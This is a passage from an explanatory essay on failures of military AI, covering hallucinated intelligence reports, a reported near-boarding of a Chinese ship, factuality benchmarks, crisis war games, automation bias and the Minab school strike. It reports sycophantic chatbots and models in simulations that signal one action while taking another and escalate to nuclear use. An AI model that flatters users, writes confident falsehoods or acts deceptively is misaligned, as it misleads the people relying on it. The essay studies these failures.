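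DARPA's main programme against such attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack. It produced free software for testing models, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patterns, and research on defences. By 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's AI office. These tools make it harder for developers to fool themselves with weak tests, but they did not solve the general problem. DARPA partly acknowledged this in 2025 when it announced SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions, which the Pentagon had no established way of doing. Daniels likewise wants the military to test its AI against battlefield conditions absent from the training data.

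Militaries can defend a model in ways that the research on single images doesn't cover, such as adding a thermal camera, keeping the software secret, or having a person choose the target. If CSIS's figures are even roughly right, terminal guidance is itself a successful defence, since it restored much of the effectiveness lost to jamming.

Whether camouflage works depends mainly on which side adapts faster. Suppose the Russians repaint their trucks every ten days and each new pattern hides them completely until the Ukrainians retrain their model. The model would miss the trucks 30% of the time if retraining takes three days, and 10% of the time if it takes one, as with Maven's overnight retraining in 2022. At the earlier pace of one image a minute, ten people could label 5,000 images in about a day, provided somebody has already filmed enough of the newly painted trucks. An army that needs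 three weeks to retrain and approve a model would never catch up.

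## False reports and poor judgement from language models

A chatbot can put a false claim into a military report without enemy interference. The claim looks like a true one because the chatbot writes both in the same fluent style. According to CNN, such a claim brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. Language models may also give poor advice even when all their facts are right. Researchers have tested for this by having models play national leaders in simulated crises.

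### Why models write fluent falsehoods

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a question q is

P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it gives a high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous collection of text. The training objective doesn't measure whether that text is true. Models still answer many questions correctly because people write down common facts often and mostly get them right.

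Suppose an analyst asks what a container holds, and the model gives "machine parts" a probability of 35%, "centrifuge parts" 30%, "ceramic tiles" 20% and everything else 15%. If the program picks an answer in proportion to these probabilities, it will name centrifuge parts three times in ten. That answer will be grammatical and sound confident, and the analyst won't see that the model gave it a probability of 30%.

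*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are most likely to get arbitrary facts wrong, such as a stranger's birthday, because these don't follow patterns that recur in millions of texts, as spelling and grammar do. The paper calculates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A ship's cargo is equally arbitrary and probably isn't in the training data, in which case the model can answer correctly only if somebody supplies the information with the question.

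Further training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the user requires. If p is the chance of being right, answering then pays only when

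p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A commander who wants 99% certainty before boarding a ship would have to set the penalty at 99 points. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on the model having a good internal estimate of p, and confidence scores are often least accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Defense One (2026) describes research at Princeton on "sycophantic" chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. In that research, a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks whether its cargo could have a nuclear use may therefore get an answer that only restates his suspicion in better wording.

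### How a claim loses its origin

Modern chatbots often search databases or the web and combine what they find. This gives them facts that their training lacked, but it can also hide where each fact came from.

In an invented case, a ship's manifest lists pressure valves, a trade website reports that the shipping company once supplied an Iranian energy firm, and an intercepted phone call mentions an urgent delivery to a laboratory. A chatbot given all three might write that the ship is carrying valves for a nuclear laboratory. None of the sources contains that claim, and the model added the word "nuclear". An analyst who checks will find all three sources genuine, which may make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

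Human analysts also sometimes draw wrong inferences from scattered clues, but a colleague can ask them where the word "nuclear" came from. A chatbot will answer that question too, but its answer is newly generated text, not a record of how it produced the original sentence.

Reformatting a model's answer makes the problem worse. In a chat window, the reader can see that a machine wrote the answer, which may contain words such as "possibly". If the analyst then asks for a standard intelligence report, the model imitates the headings and firm phrasing of that format and may leave out the doubts. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* compares this to laundering. The format used to be weak evidence of quality because somebody had to spend hours producing it, but a model can now produce it in seconds.

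Small error rates add up in a long report. If a report makes 20 factual claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such reports would contain at least one false claim.

### The report about the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The events took place that spring, during the American war against Iran.

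Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes a special operations analyst who asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

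The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. The military then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and not all of them support every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026) reprints the CNN passages that show which sources support which details. The claim about other cases comes from Ynetnews's summary.

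| Claim | Support in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| It was not an isolated case | One source |

Later retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ynetnews credits all four sources with the details about boarding and aircraft. Business Today adds that high-level commanders authorised the interception because they trusted the report's official format, a reason that the reprinted CNN passages don't mention. These articles are all based on CNN's report, so they don't confirm it.

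The public doesn't know the ship's name, its destination or the date of the incident. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. That may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick". The analyst's workplace is uncertain too. Business Today places the analyst in Hawaii, but CNN says only that the reporting on the manifest came from there.

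The most important unknown is the cargo, which CNN could not identify. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, misjudged a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as a vacuum pump, or repeated a mistake in the signals intelligence. Inventing the cargo would be a clear hallucination, but if the mistake was in the intercepts, even a perfect summary of them would have contained the same error. The chatbot's log and the original manifest would probably show which explanation is correct.

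Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The dispute caused a diplomatic row but no fighting, so the remark that the 2026 report "almost started a war" may be exaggerated, though a forced boarding in wartime is riskier than an agreed inspection in port. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," which seems a fair description of what the chatbot added.

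The late check can count in the military's favour because it caught the false report, but aircraft were reportedly already flying when officials made it. It's unclear whether a rule required the check or somebody became suspicious. Officials will probably catch similar errors if there was a rule, though perhaps just as late, but the next false report may get through if the check depended on one person's suspicion.

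### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story to The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*), saying that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. The official also said the department remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

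Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CNN obtained the letter, and Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) covered it on 20 September. The senators want the departments' inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the records of this incident and of the Minab school strike. They also want to know whether there have been other significant, undisclosed failures.

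The senators' letter relies on the press reports and adds no new evidence. It mentions only a "potential" hallucination, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry by early October. An inquiry would be useful mainly because investigators could compare the report with the chatbot's log and count similar cases, which anonymous sources can't do.

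### How often models get facts wrong

Researchers test a model's factual knowledge by asking short questions with a single correct answer. *Measuring Short-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test with questions generated from Wikipedia. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a newer test, AA-Omniscience, which covers professional fields such as law and medicine. OpenAI published the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5 alongside the work of Kalai and colleagues.

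| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o (2024) | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini (2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 thinking-mini (2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| HalluLens | GPT-4o (2024) | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% |

These figures are out of date as of October 2026, because the companies have since released several newer models. People still quote the 45% hallucination rate that HalluLens reported for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did answer.

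The SimpleQA results do not reflect everyday use, because the models had no web access and SimpleQA deliberately uses questions that an earlier model had got wrong. But the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5 thinking-mini is still useful. The older model, o4-mini, was right slightly more often, so it would rank higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many false answers. GPT-5 thinking-mini, which declined half of the questions, would be much safer for an intelligence analyst.

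Tests that resemble everyday use give mixed results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it checked answers to typical ChatGPT questions, with web search available. It found a major factual error in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version, down from 22% for its predecessor, o3. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists in 18 countries judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 31% had serious sourcing problems. Summarising recent events from several sources is quite close to what the analyst's chatbot did, but the journalists used free versions of the chatbots and counted faults such as missing context as well as falsehoods.

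There appears to be no public error rate for the chatbots on GenAI.mil, or for any language model in real intelligence work. Even a low rate would produce many errors at the Pentagon's scale. Two million people used the portal in one week. If each had asked one factual question and 1% of the answers had been wrong, the chatbots would have given 20,000 false answers, most of them harmless or obvious.

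Errors about rare and alarming things matter most, because people act on reports of them. A low base rate makes most of these reports false, as it does with missile launchers. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a model always flags that ship but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag about 11 ships. Ten of those 11 reports, or about 91%, will be false.

### Occasional and dependable success

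Headlines about AI progress often describe what a model can do some of the time. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given probability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about three hours at 80%.

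Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task a model can complete to less than a fifth. An 80% success rate is still low for a report that could lead troops to board a ship.

METR fits its results with a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily each time the task doubles in length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and p is the probability of success. Setting h = 16 hours and p = 0.8 at t = 3 hours gives a β of about 0.57. Extending the same curve gives estimates for higher success rates, which METR did not report.

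| Required success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 16 hours | METR |
| 80% | About 3 hours | METR |
| 90% | About 70 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | About 27 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated values are rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer than measured, the curve is flatter and the 99% value is even shorter. Nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape near 99%, where a few badly written tasks could distort the result. But the general pattern is plausible, since a model has more chances to fail on a long task.

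METR's tasks are mostly in software, so they provide little evidence about how well a model can identify a ship's cargo. Software is easier in one respect, because a program that doesn't work often crashes or fails a test, and its author can try again. A false sentence about cargo causes no such failure, so somebody has to look for the mistake.

### Language models in simulated crises

A model could have every fact right and still recommend something reckless. To study this, researchers put models in charge of imaginary countries.

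*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. In each run, copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, even in the scenario that began peacefully, and the escalation was hard to predict. In rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training behaved most extremely, justifying a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it!"

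Lamparth, Corso and colleagues added a comparison with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts, playing in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. But the study found considerable agreement between the experts and the models on the broad course of action, which summaries often leave out.

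In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London used newer models and much longer games. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each game two players led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both players wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from total surrender to an all-out nuclear launch and were described in words without numbers. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew that it was unintended.

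The models often announced one thing and did another. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons held the models back, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. In about 650 decisions, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

The result most relevant to fragility is that deadlines sharply changed how often Claude and GPT-5.2 won. Claude won all of its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline brought defeat close. If the pattern is real, the models' judgement is brittle, because a modest change in the scenario made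 them play very differently.

The percentages come from very few games. Payne's totals imply that Claude won all six of its open-ended games and two of its six with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time for either model. The two models' results also share six games, which they played against each other. So the evidence that deadlines affected who won is suggestive but not strong.

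Payne has published the code, so others can repeat the games with more runs and newer models, but no one appears to have published a replication yet. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), which cites Payne, covers a wider range of decisions than his crisis games. It evaluates models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

### What simulated crises can show about real advice

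In a real headquarters, a chatbot would normally draft options for an officer, and a president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The games gave the models the president's role. A model that launches missiles in a game might give a careful answer if someone asked it about the risks.

The rules of a game can also encourage aggression. Each of Payne's 21 games had a winner, and 18 ended in a knockout. A real nuclear war could leave both sides worse off than a compromise, but a model that treats the exercise as a contest may play more aggressively. The study also gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader. It had no human players, so we can't tell whether people in the same game would have backed down more often.

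Human war games share some of these faults, since the players know that nobody will die, but armed forces still learn from the games. Researchers also cannot test nuclear decisions under real conditions. Payne thinks simulations are a powerful tool if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning, which seems right.

The games are better at revealing gaps and inconsistencies in a model's output than at predicting a war. If a model never withdraws in a game, it may also omit withdrawal from a list of options it drafts for a general, and a busy general may not notice the omission. Researchers could test this by asking models for such lists and having experienced officers compare them with their own.

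In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth repeatedly asked five models the same questions about a crisis and compared the written answers. The answers differed in meaning, and for most of the models, rephrasing a question without changing its sense could alter the response more than the usual randomness in picking tokens did. A recommendation that changes when the question is reworded is a poor basis for a decision. These models are old, but an officer can try the same check on a new one in a few minutes.

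### Citations, retrieval and independent checks

The most common remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. It clearly helps with facts that the training data lack. But *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval and found that those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some vendors had advertised their products as free of hallucinations or nearly so. The tools have probably improved since, but the study shows that good documents don't guarantee a faithful answer. The chatbot in the ship incident reportedly had access to government databases too.

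Citations make a model's claims easier to check, but someone still has to read the cited documents. A document may exist and still not support the sentence that cites it, as in the invented example of the pressure valves. Citations would be more useful if they pointed to the exact passage and if the model's inferences were marked separately. Readers in that example could then have seen that the word "nuclear" had no source.

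Intelligence Community Directive 206 already requires American intelligence agencies to give references for the sources in their analytic reports. It's unclear whether the rule covered the report about the ship or whether the analyst followed it. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before the military acts on it, and that different units use different tools under inconsistent instructions. The senators want strong professional standards that keep AI errors out of any report that goes out, which is a good aim but probably impossible to achieve fully.

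Checking also takes time. If a person needs three minutes to verify each claim, a report with 20 claims takes an hour to check, which would remove much of the benefit of having a chatbot write it in 15 seconds. Armies will therefore have to choose which claims to check. In the ship incident, the case for boarding seems to have rested on a single claim about the cargo, which somebody could have compared with the original reporting on the manifest before any aircraft took off.

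An independent check can be very effective against rare false alarms. In the example of 10,000 ships, the model flagged one guilty ship and ten innocent ones. If a second, independent check confirms 90% of true reports and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, then on average 0.9 true reports and 0.5 false ones remain. A report that passes is therefore right about 64% of the time, up from 9%. After another independent check of the same quality, it is right about 97% of the time. However, the two checks together also reject about 19% of the true reports.

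As with paired sensors, extra checks don't help if they make the same mistakes. A chatbot asked whether its own answer is correct may well repeat the mistake, and a different chatbot that reads the same faulty intercept can make it too. A human reviewer helps less than expected if he tends to accept what a machine produces, a habit called automation bias. The best check on a ship's cargo uses evidence that the chatbot never had, such as a port inspector's record or a call to the people who collected the original intelligence.

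## How people and old data let errors through

Having a person approve every important decision, the usual reassurance about military AI, stops only the errors that person notices. He may miss errors because he is short of time, trusts the machine too much, or is reading a file that is years out of date. American missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, and officials who know the Pentagon's unpublished investigation describe all of these problems.

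### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. People often use the term for any mistake involving both a person and a machine, but such mistakes can have other causes, which need other remedies.

Suppose a program labels a building as a barracks, an officer approves the label, and the building turns out to be a school. If the program had been right 99 times in 100 and nothing the officer could see pointed to a school, his trust was justified despite the terrible result. If a recent photograph of a playground was open on his screen and he approved the label because the program showed high confidence in it, that is automation bias. If the photograph was two clicks away and he had 20 seconds for each building, the main cause was lack of time. An officer can also trust a program too little, for example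 by rejecting a correct label he would have accepted from a colleague.

An experiment can separate some of these causes by giving two groups the same photographs and showing only one group the program's labels. If people shown a wrong label make more mistakes than people shown no label, the label caused the extra mistakes. If that gap closes when everyone has 10 minutes instead of 20 seconds, more time fixes the problem.

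Automation bias can also appear when an automated aid fails to report something. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without one. Both groups had the same gauges, so having the aid made people less watchful.

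### Experiments with military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) studied automation bias in a national security setting, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their first answer.

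People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a one-hour introduction to AI could make soldiers more likely to over-rely on it, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, who had less practice than an air defence crew and nothing at stake.

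Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, used a harsher task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

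This result is alarming, but switching could have been rational. A participant who thought he was right 70% of the time and the robot 80% of the time should have switched, because when they disagreed, the robot would be right about 63% of the time. His mistake would have been believing the 80% figure, which nothing in the robot's record supported. Participants also couldn't check the images again, because they had vanished by then. No published experiment appears to have run this kind of test on the staff who use Maven.

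### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was once inside the military compound but was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

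Anyone who looked could have recognised the building as a school. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a website with dozens of photographs of pupils, a local business listing, and playground markings in recent satellite images. Reuters also found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, which suggests that the missiles hit the targets planners had chosen. The military's records already listed the school as a naval base, so the error did not require a recognition model to misidentify it.

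In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

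So many failures are more likely to have a shared cause, as with the drone boats that idled together, than to come from simple carelessness. The cause could be, for example, the lack of an easy way to move a remark from one system to another.

The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. But an image from 2018 already shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, so a picture from 2019 could have revealed the school. Perhaps nobody studied the old picture closely, or its resolution was too low.

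Sources differ on the number of dead. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, gives the count by Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke with teachers, parents and first responders. The September figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

| Who gives the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
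|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News, in WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian Red Crescent, in TimesLIVE | 175 | Not given |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in TimesLIVE | Not given | 150 students |

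Several sources agree on a toll of 120 or slightly more children, while the totals differ more. In March the American government had not confirmed any toll, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that every figure came from the Iranian regime. Her warning was fair then but is less so since Drop Site's interviews. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, which answers her question about what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school.

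### What the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found

A general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, led the investigation. The Pentagon hasn't published his report, and almost everything known about it comes from anonymous officials, who choose what to reveal.

These officials told the Los Angeles Times that small failures had accumulated. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

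Some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from. Their error resembles that of the students with the silent flight aid, since a user who expects a warning will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. But the leaks don't show whether the personnel had any contrary evidence, such as a recent photograph. If they had none, they misunderstood the software, which isn't automation bias in the strict sense.

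According to a CNN report from July, users ignored automatic warnings that the file on the target was out of date. If so, the people were more at fault than the September account suggests. It is unclear whether the warnings reached the staff who worked in Maven.

The military also had fewer people to check for risks to civilians. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but these teams' work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target.

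Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional step that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this step for the first strikes of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Centcom used it for Minab. Making vetting compulsory could prevent a repetition if commanders skipped it. But if they did use it, the vetters missed a school that had a website, and compulsory vetting of the same quality would probably miss similar errors.

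### Did Maven select the school?

Members of Congress have asked whether Maven selected the school. The site's record, with its wrong classification, went into Maven along with other potential targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, so the best public answer is that Maven did not discover the site. The software may have moved the school up the list, but the decisive error was already in the data. There is no public account of how much of the ranking the software did and how much people did. The Decoder notes that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude, but there is no public account of what Claude did with the Minab record.

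Former officials mostly blame people and stale data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting was neglected as a career and declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. As a founder of Maven, he has some reason to defend it, but he is also criticizing the institution he served.

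Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts provide for.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) had given a similar warning two years earlier in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They argue that a decision support system needs a clear scope, because operators tend to use a flexible tool for tasks nobody has tested it on. They also advise commanders to ask how often the data are updated, and a clear answer to that question might have been enough to prevent the error at Minab.

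After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The change fits both the company's claim that such checks were not part of the product and the critics' claim that software meant to work so fast should have included them.

Stale data was probably the main cause. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Centcom would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran, and the error would have been on that list with or without Maven. AI probably contributed by making it possible to process so many targets so quickly. Slower work might have given somebody time to look at a new photograph. But reviewers didn't correct the record in the years between 2019 and 2026, so a few more hours might not have helped.

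### The official findings and what they leave open

NPR has confirmed that a preliminary internal Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible for the missile strike, according to WBOI. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran fired the missile, and in July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report isn't binding but could help later court cases. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports a White House spokeswoman's reply, which didn't address how the school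 became a target but said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The investigators submitted their report in April, according to one of the June sources. In July, lawmakers demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon still describes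 the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

Investigators could settle most of the dispute about AI with Maven's logs, if the logs are good enough to show when the Minab record entered the system, what raised its priority, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them, and how long each reviewer spent on the file.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military crews relied too much on automation long before machine learning. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In 2003 it classified them using engineers' written rules about features such as speed and flight path. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people on board.

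On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the rules for that category were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no data link to the wider network. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms.

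On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer did not intend to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Tornado's crew died partly because of automation bias, but the Patriot operators also lacked time and a second source of information. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. Because aircraft so outnumbered missiles, software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

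### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

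A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. This is not a death toll, because the army didn't strike everyone on the list. The rate also depends on the definition of a militant used in the sample check, and a loose definition would make the system look more accurate.

The reported check, confirming that the target was male, could not have caught many of these errors. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Most of these people would be men, so they would pass. A quick check was clearly attractive, since checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

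The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says that analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the claim that Lavender scores people, but it doesn't directly contradict the claim about 20-second checks, because officers can ignore a rule. Both the 10% and the 20-second figures come from anonymous witnesses, and no outside investigator has published records that would confirm or refute them.

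### How many errors a review leaves

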